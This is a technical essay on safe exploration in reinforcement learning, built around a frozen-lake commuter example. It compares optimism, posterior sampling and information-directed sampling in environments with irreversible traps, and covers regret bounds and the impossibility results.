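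Separate margins would cause a second accident on the lake. If a crane lifted the R-MAX agent out and returned it home, the agent would drive to the office and try the ice from that side, because its model still lists that crossing as unknown. A commuter whose hypotheses treat the lake as one sheet of ice would rule out both crossings after the first accident. But better hypotheses can't prevent the first accident as long as one of them is that the ice is thick on both sides.

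### What optimism does well

Optimism is among the best methods when resets make every mistake temporary. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds For Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an optimistic algorithm for episodes of length $H$. After enough steps, its regret is at most of the order of $\sqrt{HSAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound for any algorithm. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present this algorithm and a refined version called MVP as their two model-based methods for learning by acting. They report that model-based methods can now reach the statistical optimum even when data are very scarce.

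Exploring at random instead can be hopelessly slow. Osband and Van Roy tested agents on a chain of $N$ states where only the policy of going right at every step earns anything on average. The number of episodes that inefficient exploration needs grows like $2^N$, which is about $10^{15}$ for a chain of 50 states. UCRL2's learning time grew roughly like $N^5$, which is about 300 million for the same chain, ignoring constant factors.

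An optimist also stops doing what it knows to be bad. An agent that picks one of two actions at random a tenth of the time will drive onto the ice in 5% of its choices at home for as long as it runs, whereas an optimist with resets gives up the ice for good once the data rule it out. That may take many tries, though: for three states, ten-step plans and an accuracy of 0.1, Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof requires more than 1.7 billion tries of an action before R-MAX marks it as known. Practical versions use far fewer, but the agent still repeats the accident if they require more than one.

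An optimist takes a catastrophic action only if at least one plausible hypothesis recommends it. If a designer enters the thin ice into R-MAX's model as a known fact, the agent takes the road from the first day, and its optimism leads it to explore only harmless unknowns such as side streets. The prior knowledge has to cover every trap within the agent's reach, but it can otherwise be incomplete.

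In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) use less specific knowledge. They give the learner a map of which states each action can lead to, without probabilities or rewards. Their method uses the map to find regions within which the agent can always return to where it was, and lets ordinary learning algorithms explore each region. The map shows that the lake bottom has no exit, but not that it is a bad place to stay. To learn that, the learner still needs data from the lake bottom, which Yu and Heidt note may have to come from several separate runs or a simulator.

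### Cheap and expensive uncertainty

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a refinement in which an agent is optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it could resolve only by risking a large one. The commuter should assume that an unknown side street is fast, since she would lose at most ten minutes by trying it. She should assume that the ice is thin until she can check more safely, such as by drilling a hole near the shore.

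Kosoy sketches one way to put this into practice. Each hypothesis has a list of the actions that are safe in each state if it is true. The agent starts with only the actions that are safe under all its hypotheses, and learns where they lead. This rules out some hypotheses, and more actions may be safe under all the remaining ones. The agent repeats this until it finds an optimal policy or can learn nothing more. For example, if drilling is on every list and shows that the ice is thick, the agent can rule out the thin-ice hypothesis and cross.

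The same approach could help with mistakes that are serious but can be undone. A bound based on the diameter depends on the worst mistake the agent could make, even if that mistake is easy to avoid. Kosoy suggests treating serious but reversible mistakes as traps over short periods, which might give stronger guarantees and faster learning in ordinary environments too.

The proposal relies on the lists being right. If a dangerous hypothesis is the only one left, or if every hypothesis wrongly lists the crossing as safe, the agent drives onto the ice as readily as R-MAX does. If no safe action distinguishes thick ice from thin, it stays on the road forever, as any other pessimistic agent would. Kosoy left open what regret bounds such an agent could achieve, and presented the principle as a possible approximation to the best Bayesian policy, which is generally too hard to compute when there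 are traps.

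## Is posterior sampling safer than optimism?

An optimistic agent drives onto the ice as soon as its plausible set includes the thick-ice hypothesis. A posterior-sampling agent with the same beliefs may draw the thin-ice hypothesis instead and take the road, perhaps for many days. This makes it safer than the optimist if it learns enough about the ice in the meantime to stop drawing the thick-ice hypothesis, but if it learns nothing, it will eventually draw that hypothesis and have the same accident.

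### One hypothesis per episode

The version of the method for decision processes is posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL. Strens proposed it in 2000 as a heuristic, and Osband and colleagues proved a regret bound for it in 2013. Each episode has four steps:

1. The agent draws one complete decision process, with all its rewards and transition probabilities, from the posterior.
2. It works out the best policy for that process, as if it were certain that the process is the true one.
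3. It follows this policy until the episode ends and records what happens.
4. It updates the posterior on what it recorded.

The agent could instead make a new draw before every action. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) uses a chain of states to explain why it shouldn't. At each state, the agent can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave the chain for zero reward. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by going there. An agent that draws once per episode goes all the way whenever it draws +1, so it gets there after two episodes on average. An agent that redraws at every state leaves with probability one half each time, so in a chain of 21 states it needs about a million episodes to reach the last one.

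The agent that keeps its draw reaches the end just as quickly when the reward there is −1. If the reward were −1000, or the last state were a trap, it would still take two episodes on average to get there, because it draws the favourable hypothesis half the time no matter how bad the alternative is. The redrawing agent is safer in this example only because it hardly explores.

Keeping one draw also delays the response to new evidence. Suppose the commuter draws the thick-ice hypothesis in the morning and hears a loud crack twenty metres from the shore. The crack is strong evidence that the ice is thin, but PSRL doesn't update until the episode ends. She turns back only if her policy for the day already includes turning back at that point, and she chose that policy assuming the ice would hold.

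### Optimism on average

Osband and Van Roy describe posterior sampling as a random form of optimism. They call a random quantity $X$ stochastically optimistic for another, $Y$, if for every convex and increasing function $u$

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$$

Such a function gives extra weight to high values, so the condition concerns the average and the upper end of each distribution. In PSRL, $X$ is the value the agent expects in the process it has drawn, and $Y$ is the best value achievable in the true environment. If the prior is accurate, the two have the same distribution given the data so far, so the condition holds with equality. This condition is much weaker than ordinary optimism. UCRL2's imagined value is almost never below the true best value, while a posterior-sampling agent may underestimate that value in most episodes. *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (O'Donoghue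 and Lattimore) similarly places posterior sampling for bandits in a wider set of "optimistic" Bayesian policies that share one regret bound.

Osband and Van Roy use this connection to transfer guarantees from optimism to PSRL. Suppose that an optimistic algorithm has regret of at most $f(\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ in every environment, and that its proof follows the standard recipe of an optimism term plus an estimation term. Then over $T$ steps

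$$\text{Bayesian regret of PSRL} \le 2f(1/T) + 2$$

Bayesian regret is expected regret averaged over all environments, each weighted by its prior probability.

The first step of the proof is to show that the optimism term is zero on average, because the drawn process and the true one have the same distribution. For example, suppose a day on the road is worth 0.5, a day that starts on the ice is worth 1 if the ice is thick and 0 if it is thin, and thick ice has probability 0.1. The best achievable value and the value the agent expects both average 0.55. The agent expects more than it gets only if it draws thick ice when the ice is thin, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It then expects 1 and gets 0, so the estimation term averages 0.09. This is also the expected regret, half of which comes from crossing thin ice and half from taking the road when the ice would have held.

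The second step bounds the estimation term. The optimist's plausible set depends only on the data, so it is as likely to contain the drawn process as the true one. When it contains both, Osband and Van Roy compare both the value the agent expects and the value it gets with the value the optimist predicts. Each comparison adds at most $f$, which gives the factor of two. The final 2 covers the cases in which either process lies outside the set, which have probability at most $2/T$ and regret at most $T$.

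### Where the guarantee stops

This theorem transfers an optimistic algorithm's bound to posterior sampling, but the bound still depends on the same conditions. Osband and Van Roy assume that every episode ends in a reset. UCRL2 does not need resets, but its bound is infinite when the agent can reach a state from which it cannot return, and doubling that bound still gives no protection. Agrawal and Jia studied an optimistic version of PSRL without resets in 2017, and their bound also grows with the diameter.

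An agent can also do well on average but poorly in particular environments. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the agent may learn slowly in some hard cases despite a good Bayesian bound. If the true environment had a prior probability of 0.01, the expected regret there could be up to a hundred times the average.

Recent work has strengthened the theory but kept these conditions. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that unmodified PSRL achieves the best possible growth rate of Bayesian regret for the hardest priors. When the environment's rules may differ from step to step, the leading term over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs either gave a worse rate or restricted the prior. Their result still requires exact draws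 from the posterior, exact planning, episodes of fixed length and rewards between 0 and 1. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) extends regret bounds to tasks with unbounded continuous states, such as positions and speeds.

Goo and Hong also point out that the factor-of-two theorem covers only optimistic algorithms that choose one environment from a plausible set, as UCRL2 does. The algorithm that Azar and colleagues analysed instead adds a bonus to its value estimates at each step, and the resulting values may not fit any single environment. Its sharper bound therefore doesn't transfer to PSRL through the theorem, so Goo and Hong needed a new proof.

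### Learning about the ice from the road

Goo and Hong's result covers priors in which an observation in one place changes beliefs about another, and posterior sampling can be safer under such priors. Suppose the road passes a pond that freezes in the same weather as the lake. The commuter initially gives thick ice on the lake a probability of 0.1, and what they see at the pond each day is twice as likely if the lake ice is thin than if it is thick. Each day on the road then halves the odds of thick ice.

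A posterior-sampling commuter crosses with probability 10% on the first morning. If she keeps taking the road, the probability falls to 5.3% on the second morning, 2.7% on the third and 1.4% on the fourth. Because it falls so quickly, the probability that she ever crosses is only about 19%. Without evidence from the pond, the daily probability would stay at 10% and she would be certain to cross eventually. An optimist with a 95% plausible set crosses on the first morning, before seeing the pond, even though two days of evidence would have removed thick ice from the set.

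This advantage depends on the prior. If the prior treats the lake and the pond as unrelated, the commuter can look at the pond every day for a year and still sample the hypothesis that the lake's ice is thick as often as before. The risk also depends on the total probability of all dangerous hypotheses. If each of a hundred hypotheses has probability 0.1% and would lead the agent to take a different fatal shortcut, the agent has a 10% chance of taking one on the first day.

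### Enormous rewards and enormous losses

The researcher Scott Garrabrant defends posterior sampling because it limits the influence of hypotheses that predict enormous rewards. Suppose a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million predicts a reward of a billion for crossing the lake. It adds 1000 to the expected reward of crossing, so an agent that maximises expected reward may cross at once, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. A posterior-sampling agent follows the hypothesis in only one episode in a million, however large the predicted reward is.

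Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, derives the rule from a kind of proportional vote. Let $a_h$ be the best action under hypothesis $h$, and $\pi(a)$ the probability of choosing action $a$. The agent selects the probabilities that solve

$$\max_\pi \sum_h w(h) \log \pi(a_h)$$

where $w(h)$ is again the posterior probability of $h$. This maximises a geometric average of the probabilities of choosing each hypothesis's best action. The solution is probability matching. Rewards affect only which action is best under each hypothesis, so a larger reward can't buy a larger share.

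The same rule protects the agent from false warnings. In Garrabrant's example, a hypothesis is almost true but wrongly predicts that a certain action will get the agent eaten by wolves. An agent that maximises expected reward may avoid the action forever and never discover the error. A posterior-sampling agent takes the action whenever it draws a hypothesis that recommends it, and the hypothesis with the false warning loses probability when the agent isn't eaten. But in this argument rewards are bounded and an action is judged by its reward in the same round, so being eaten counts as one very bad round.

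If the wolves are real, the rule gives a true warning no more influence than a false promise. Suppose the only hypothesis that predicts the wolves has probability 0.001, and the action looks best under all the others. The agent then takes the action in the first episode with probability 0.999, however terrible the predicted outcome is. Garrabrant's argument is therefore much stronger for promises than for warnings, because ignoring a false promise does no harm, while ignoring a true warning may be fatal.

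The designer can change this by dividing the uncertainty differently. Garrabrant notes that posterior sampling treats chance within a hypothesis differently from uncertainty between hypotheses. With separate hypotheses for thick and thin ice, an agent that gives thin ice a probability of 0.03 almost always crosses, even if falling through means a loss of 1000. If a single hypothesis gives the ice a 3% chance of breaking, the agent weighs that loss against the reward and takes the road. But if the designer puts all uncertainty into one hypothesis, the agent maximises expected reward and no longer explores.

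### Why proofs widen the posterior

A designer may want a regret bound that holds in every environment, not just on average. Most proofs of such bounds require the agent to draw an optimistic hypothesis with at least a fixed probability, which the ordinary posterior doesn't always ensure.

Researchers have studied this most closely in linear bandits, where an action's average reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and the weights are unknown. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimistic draws become rarer as $d$ grows, which makes the regret bound grow exponentially with $d$. The usual remedy is to widen the posterior, so that draws vary more than the data alone justify.

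Jaiswal and colleagues show that widening the posterior amounts to discounting the evidence. Their agent raises the likelihood of its data to a power $\alpha$ of about $1/d$, so each observation counts as only about $1/d$ of an observation. This brings the regret bound down to the order of $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Optimistic algorithms achieve $d\sqrt{T}$, and they prove that discounting the evidence this much does add the extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

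Discounting also weakens the evidence from the pond. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a day on the road multiplies the odds of thick ice by 0.93 instead of 0.5. This raises the probability that the commuter ever drives onto the lake from 19% to 80%.

Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove that posterior sampling can match the optimistic rate without widening the posterior, up to logarithmic factors, when the set of actions is smooth and evenly curved, like a ball. A small change in the draw then changes the action only slightly, which causes only a small extra loss. A frozen lake fits this condition poorly, because a car that is safe near the shore can fall through the ice a short distance farther out.

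Abeille and colleagues contrast their result with examples in which the regret of posterior sampling without widening grows linearly with time. In these examples, an arm they call a "trap" gives poor reward and no information. The agent could leave it at any time, but learns nothing that would make it do so. Widening helps the agent avoid getting stuck this way, but makes it more likely to fall into a trap it can't leave.

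### Taking the most favourable of many draws

In decision processes, an agent can restore optimism by making several draws and using the most favourable one. The survey lists such algorithms as a remedy for the hard cases that a Bayesian average can hide. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) proves a near-optimal bound that holds in every environment for an algorithm called OPSRL. The algorithm widens the posterior, makes several draws of each action's transition probabilities, and uses the draw with the highest value. Its prior also includes an imaginary state whose reward is above the real maximum, much like the fictitious state in R-MAX.

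The number of draws grows only logarithmically, but it can be large enough to remove most of the caution that comes from sampling. For three states, two actions, ten-step episodes, a thousand episodes and a 5% chance of failure, Tiapkin and colleagues' formula gives 178 draws. If each draw has a 1% chance of making the ice look safe, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the 178 does. An agent using a single draw would go onto the ice in one episode in a hundred, while an agent using OPSRL would probably go onto it in the first episode.

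*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) explains why using a single draw makes it hard to prove results about long plans. The agent in the paper estimates the value of each action directly, without a full model of the environment, and bases each estimate on the one for the next step. If the estimate at each step has a 0.16 probability of being optimistic, the probability that all ten are optimistic in a ten-step plan is about one in a hundred million. Taking the highest of several draws at every step makes optimism more likely, but the errors can then multiply from step to step.

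Their solution is to choose actions with single draws and use the highest of several draws only to estimate the value of the next state. This extra optimism helps prove a worst-case regret bound, but the plain version, with single draws, did better in their experiments. A designer worried about traps has a further reason to prefer the plain version, because the bound for the optimistic one assumes resets.

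### Hazards missing from an ensemble

Exact draws from the posterior are often impractical for large models. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of models, each on a copy of the data with its own small random changes. In each round, the agent picks one model at random and acts as if it were true.

*Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that an ensemble with at most $d/2$ members can have regret that grows in proportion to time in some linear bandits. About $d \log T$ members are enough to match the regret rate of widened posterior sampling. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduces this to about $d \log d + d \log \log T$ by drawing new random alterations whenever the data have changed substantially. With $d = 10$ features and $T = 10^6$ rounds, the two formulas give about 138 and 49 members, but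 the proofs multiply these numbers by large constants.

These results concern regret, and an ensemble large enough for low regret may still leave out an improbable hazard. If ten members are independent draws and thin ice has probability 0.03, there is a 74% chance that none of them includes it. With a hundred members, the chance is still 5%. Missing the hazard hardly changes how a posterior-sampling agent acts, because the agent would have crossed in 97% of episodes anyway. The omission matters more to a designer who wants to use the ensemble to check for danger.

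An ensemble can also give a dangerous hypothesis too much weight. If thick ice has probability 0.03, there is a 26% chance that at least one of ten members includes it. When that happens, the agent drives onto the lake in at least 10% of episodes rather than 3%.

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows that in bandits, even small errors in the posterior can cause regret that grows in proportion to time. The agent may explore too little or too much, depending on the kind of error. For some kinds, forcing the agent to explore a little can reduce the regret, but on the lake this would mean sometimes crossing for no reason. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) adds that these failures are worst cases. Regret can still grow more slowly than time if the approximation neither underweights hypotheses that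 the posterior supports nor adds weight to those it rules out, except by small amounts.

### Safe actions that no hypothesis recommends

Even with an exact posterior, the agent can pass over a safe action that is second-best under every hypothesis. Suppose the commuter knows that the ice is thick on one side of the lake and thin on the other, but not which. Crossing on the thick side is worth 1, the thin side is a trap, and the road is worth 0.9. The best action under each hypothesis is a crossing, so posterior sampling never chooses the road. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the commuter has a one-half chance of ending up in the trap on the first day under either posterior sampling or optimism.

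She could drill a hole before driving out, which would take ten minutes and show which side is thick. But PSRL plans as if the hypothesis it drew were certain, and under either hypothesis drilling only wastes ten minutes. The same reasoning rules out asking a mentor if asking reduces reward at all. An agent that samples hypotheses this way can learn from a warning it happens to see, but it won't give up even a little reward to look for one.

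## Does seeking information make a learner more careful or more reckless?

Unlike a posterior-sampling agent, an agent using information-directed sampling (IDS) may drill a hole to find out which side of the lake has thick ice, because IDS considers the information gained from an action as well as its reward. This makes the agent more careful on the lake, but valuing information can also lead it to take an action it knows to be harmful.

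### What information is worth

The information gain in the IDS formula is an expected drop in entropy. If $\alpha(a)$ is the posterior probability that action $a$ is best, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_a \alpha(a) \log_2 \alpha(a)$$

When the two sides of the lake are equally likely to be the thick one, $H$ is 1 bit, and a hole that shows which side is thick provides that full bit of information.

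Crossing on the thick side is worth 1 and taking the road is worth 0.9. Suppose that drilling and then taking the road is worth 0.8. Taking the road without drilling has a regret of 0.1 and provides no information, while drilling has a regret of 0.2 and provides 1 bit. The formula from the earlier lake example gives a drilling probability of 0.1/(0.2 − 0.1), or 1, so the agent drills on the first day and crosses on the thick side from the second. It never crosses without knowing which side is thick, because that would provide the same bit with a regret of at least 0.5.

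Russo and Van Roy prove that if the ratio of squared expected regret to expected information gain never exceeds $\Psi$ in any round, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\Psi H T}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. The bound holds because the agent can expect to gain at most $H$ in information, and $\Psi$ limits the squared regret per unit gained. With natural logarithms, IDS keeps $\Psi$ at or below half the number of actions, and at or below 1/2 if the result of any action reveals the rewards all the others would have given.

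### The revealing action

One of Russo and Van Roy's examples shows how much the other rules can lose by ignoring information. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 side streets is a short cut and gives a reward of 1, while the others are dead ends and give 0. Another action gives a reward of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of the street with the short cut. This action can't be the best one, because its reward is never more than 0.5, but a learner that tries it can work out from the reward which street is the short cut.

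An optimistic agent never takes the revealing action, because any untried street might give a reward of 1. A posterior-sampling agent never takes it either, because entering a street is the best action under every hypothesis it could sample. Both agents therefore try the streets one at a time and enter 499.5 dead ends on average.

IDS takes the revealing action in the first round and gains all 9.97 bits, whereas trying a single street gains about 0.011. In this example, the revealing action also has a slightly higher average reward than a street chosen at random, 0.004 compared with 0.001. The agent loses about 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

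IDS keeps its advantage even when no single action reveals everything. In another example, the agent can test any group of candidates together. IDS tests half the remaining candidates each time, so it finds the right one among 1,024 in ten rounds.

### When the revealing action does harm

Subtracting 9 from the revealing action's payoff brings it to about −9. The commuter could now drive out onto the lake and see which street is the short cut, but she knows the ice would break just afterwards. This action is harmful under all 1,000 hypotheses, so the danger does not depend on which one is true. Optimism and posterior sampling still never choose it.

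Let $\Delta_1 = 0.999$ be the expected regret of an untried street and $g_1 = 0.0114$ its information gain in bits. For the harmful test, $\Delta_0 = 9.996$ and $g_0 = 9.966$. If the agent takes the test with probability $q$, IDS minimises

$$\frac{\left(\Delta_1 + q(\Delta_0 - \Delta_1)\right)^2}{g_1 + q(g_0 - g_1)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q = \frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_0 - \Delta_1} - \frac{2g_1}{g_0 - g_1} = 0.111 - 0.002 = 0.109$$

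The ratio is 87.5 if the agent only tries streets, 10.0 if it always takes the test, and 3.6 at this mixture. A few dead ends hardly change the numbers, so the agent is almost equally likely to take the harmful test in each round. It does so after about nine rounds on average, and the probability that it ever does so is about 99%.

If the commuter can climb out and drive on, taking the test at once loses about 10 in total, compared with 499.5 for searching street by street. The test is the better choice even when only 11 rounds remain. IDS loses about 18 on average because it usually tries several streets before taking the test.

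The rule also sets a reasonable limit on how much harm to accept. By the formula, $q$ reaches zero when the test's reward is about −436. With unlimited time, the test is worth taking until its reward falls to about −498, so IDS is slightly too cautious. On the lake with a single unknown crossing, the probability never reached zero because only the ice provided information, whereas here the streets also provide a little.

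If the commuter can't get out, the test is unacceptable. She learns which street is the short cut but can never drive down it. Over 1,000 rounds, with a reward of 0 in each round after the fall, she loses about 1,009, which is more than she would lose by visiting a dead end every day. Yet $q$ is still 0.109, because neither the regret for this round nor the information gain has changed. IDS gives a bit of information the same value whether or not the agent can use it later.

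### Information for its own sake

An agent that ignores regret and only seeks information is certain to take the harmful test in the first round, whether the reward is −9 or −9 million. Limiting the agent to seeking information about which action is best doesn't help, because the test reveals that. Russo and Van Roy note that two earlier methods worked this way. Those methods were intended for finding the best setting of an expensive process, where only the final answer counts, not the results along the way.

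An agent that seeks information about the whole environment has further reasons to experiment. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that may show a customer any selection of its products. The customer picks her favourite from the selection, and the shop earns 1 if her pick is her favourite overall, 1/2 if it is her second favourite, and so on. Showing everything is always optimal, so the shop has nothing to learn about the best action. But if the agent running the shop adds a bonus for information about her full ranking, it starts to hide her favourites to see what she picks next. With 1,000 products and a bonus of 0.2 per natural unit of information (about 1.44 bits), it keeps doing this for about 850 rounds.

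*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, Inq, that experiments more often the more it expects to learn about its whole environment, whatever the reward. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) calls the general problem of seeking information without regard to reward the "curse of curiosity". It quotes Howard's 1966 remark that losing all one's assets and having whale steak for supper convey the same information if they are equally likely.

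Lu and colleagues therefore have the designer choose a learning target, which is what the agent tries to find out. The target determines which dangers are worth investigating. Suppose the road is faster than the lake even when the ice is thick. Taking the road is then the best action under every hypothesis, so crossing the lake provides no information about the best action, and IDS with that target never crosses. An agent whose target is the whole environment still has a reason to go out on the ice.

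A designer can narrow the target further by asking only for an action that is good enough. Lu and colleagues go through a list of actions and set the target to the first one whose average reward is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best. In the drilling example, the road is worth 0.9 and the best crossing is worth 1. With a tolerance of 0.1 and the road first on the list, the agent has nothing left to learn and takes the road every day. A tolerance can also help when no action is dangerous. In Lu and colleagues' simulations with 5,000 actions and 1,000 rounds, a posterior-sampling agent had less regret with a moderate tolerance than when it looked for the best action, although too large a tolerance raised regret again.

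Because IDS seeks information only about which action is best, it also leaves some dangers unexamined. If thin ice might either soak the commuter or drown her, the road is best in both cases, so IDS doesn't investigate which is true. That is sensible for an agent that can stay on the road, but it doesn't help a designer who needs to know how bad an accident would be.

### Looking several steps ahead

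In a decision process, regret has to include the later consequences of an action. Lu and colleagues use the shortfall

$$V_*(h) - Q_*(h, a)$$

where $V_*(h)$ is the most reward the agent can still expect in the true environment after history $h$, and $Q_*(h,a)$ is the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ next. Falling into a trap has a large shortfall because it includes all the reward the agent can no longer earn.

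This makes IDS much more careful, but not safe. Suppose again that thick ice has probability 0.1 and that thin ice leads to a reward of 0 from then on. With $m$ rounds left, the expected shortfall is 0.05 for the road and $0.45m$ for the ice. If the agent counts the information it gains in the next round, it drives onto the ice with probability $0.05/(0.45m - 0.05)$. With 1,000 rounds left, this is about 0.00011, compared with 0.125 when the agent considers only the regret for one round. But the probability rises as the end approaches, because there is less reward left to lose. The agent has about a 23% chance of driving onto the ice before the last 100 rounds, and a 58% chance over all 1,000 rounds.

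Information can be delayed too. If the agent learns something only at the end of a long corridor, the first steps provide no information, and a ratio based on the next observation is infinite. Lu and colleagues therefore count the information gained over the next $\tau$ steps. This is hard to calculate because it depends on what the agent does later, so in their practical version, value-IDS, they approximate it by pretending that the agent will observe the long-run value $Q_*(h,a)$ of the action it takes.

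In the lake example, value-IDS treats each action as if it revealed that action's long-run value. The long-run value of taking the road today includes the value of crossing the ice from tomorrow onwards if it is thick, so observing that value would reveal the thickness. If the imagined observation has no noise, value-IDS treats the road as being as informative as the ice. It therefore stays on the road until the last round and learns nothing. This keeps it out of the trap for almost the whole time, but it would behave the same way if falling in lost only one day's reward.

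Lu and colleagues prove a regret bound for value-IDS only in a simple class of problems, where episodes last $\tau$ steps and the only unknown is whether the final reward is 0 or 1. The bound is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tau T/2}$, which avoids the exponential growth in regret under random exploration. They also prove a more general bound that needs no resets, but it depends on the information ratio, which a trap makes large. In the lake example with the one-round information gain, this bound is about 0.21 per round, while an agent that never leaves the road loses only 0.05.

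Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, prove broader guarantees for episodes that always restart from the same state. Their agent chooses a policy for a whole episode, so both regret and information refer to the episode. If it tries to learn the whole environment, its Bayesian regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{8\,S^3A^2H^4K\log(SKH)}$$

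where $S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of states and actions. They also define a simplified target that ignores differences with little effect on the value of the best policy. This removes a factor of $S$ under the square root. For three states, two actions and ten-step episodes, it reduces the number of episodes before the bound is informative from about 1.5 million to about 110,000. However, finding the simplified target takes an impractical search.

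Since computing the ratio over whole policies is also slow, Hao and Lattimore propose a version that adds a bonus for information to the reward. It has nearly the same bound, but the bonus can be very large. For three states, ten-step episodes and 1,000 episodes, their recommended setting adds about 57 units of reward for each natural unit of information. If the probability that the ice is thick is 0.1, the bonus for finding out is about 18.5, while the reward for a whole episode is at most 10. The agent therefore crosses in the first episode. This is reasonable if the agent is reset the next morning, but in a trap it would never benefit from what it learned.

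*Information-directed sampling for bandits*, a 2025 primer, extends the theory to agents that give later rewards less weight. It bounds their regret in terms of the information ratio and the initial uncertainty. But no action in a bandit can trap the agent, and none of these results gives a useful guarantee when one mistake may be permanent.

### Adding safety constraints

Little work seems to add safety constraints to IDS itself. The closest methods come from Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best settings of a process with few tests. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) chooses tests that reveal the most about which other settings are safe, while aiming never to violate the safety constraint. With this method, the commuter would drill where the ice is already known to hold and use the result to judge the ice farther out.

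An agent that seeks information only about safety may spend time learning about safe actions that are of no use to it. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore also seeks information about the best achievable value. In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues study a learner for linear bandits that can also avoid unnecessary investigation. It can rule out an action by showing either that the action is unsafe or that a better safe action exists, and it takes into account how hard each would be to show. It need not investigate the danger of an action if it can show that a better safe one exists.

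Other rules have constrained versions with regret guarantees. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) adapts posterior sampling to constrained decision processes, and *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) bounds the expected number of violations for Dri-MED, a bandit strategy it introduces. Because these bounds still allow some violations, they do not help when the first one is fatal.

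A strict constraint would rule out the harmful test on the lake, whether or not the commuter could climb out. If she could, the constraint would raise her loss from about 10 with the test to an average of 499.5 from searching the streets one by one.

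## Must an agent that learns to act optimally try the fatal action?

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent can only guess which of two untried actions is the good one. In the version in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, say 1 and 0 per round. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) gives an earlier example in which an agent's first output decides all its future reward, so no single agent does well in both possible worlds.

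### No rule can guarantee low regret

Let $p$ be the probability that a rule picks the action on the left. If hell is on the left, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is $pT$, and if hell is on the right, it is $(1-p)T$. Whatever $p$ is, one of these is at least $T/2$, so no rule can guarantee less regret than a coin toss, whose expected regret still grows in proportion to time. A safe third action that always pays 0.5 would protect the agent but not lower this figure, because always choosing it would also earn $T/2$ less than heaven.

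Kosoy makes a similar point about Bayesian regret. A prior is learnable if some algorithm's Bayesian regret, measured as a share of the possible reward, goes to zero as the agent becomes more far-sighted. A prior that contains traps is in general unlearnable. For instance, if heaven is equally likely to be on either side, every algorithm loses half the possible reward on average, however long it runs.

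Some priors with traps are learnable. The commuter's prior, for example, is learnable if she can drill a hole to find out which side has thick ice. But Kosoy notes that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard.

### Acting optimally from wherever the agent ends up

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, set a lower standard. The agent doesn't have to make up for its early mistakes, but in the long run it must do as well as anyone could from its current position. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve in environment $\mu$ after history $h_t$, and $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ the value of the agent's own policy. Both discount later rewards and use a scale on which maximal reward forever is worth 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

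$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap has to vanish:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(V^*_\mu(h_k) - V^\pi_\mu(h_k)\right) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever if the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero. In a bandit, it could pull the worse arm in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling that arm must shrink to zero.

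Like Strehl and Littman's measure of regret, both definitions start from the agent's own history, so an agent that has entered hell counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter consider this an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

The strongest results cover all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These include worlds that never reset, worlds in which no situation recurs, and worlds whose rules change on a certain date.

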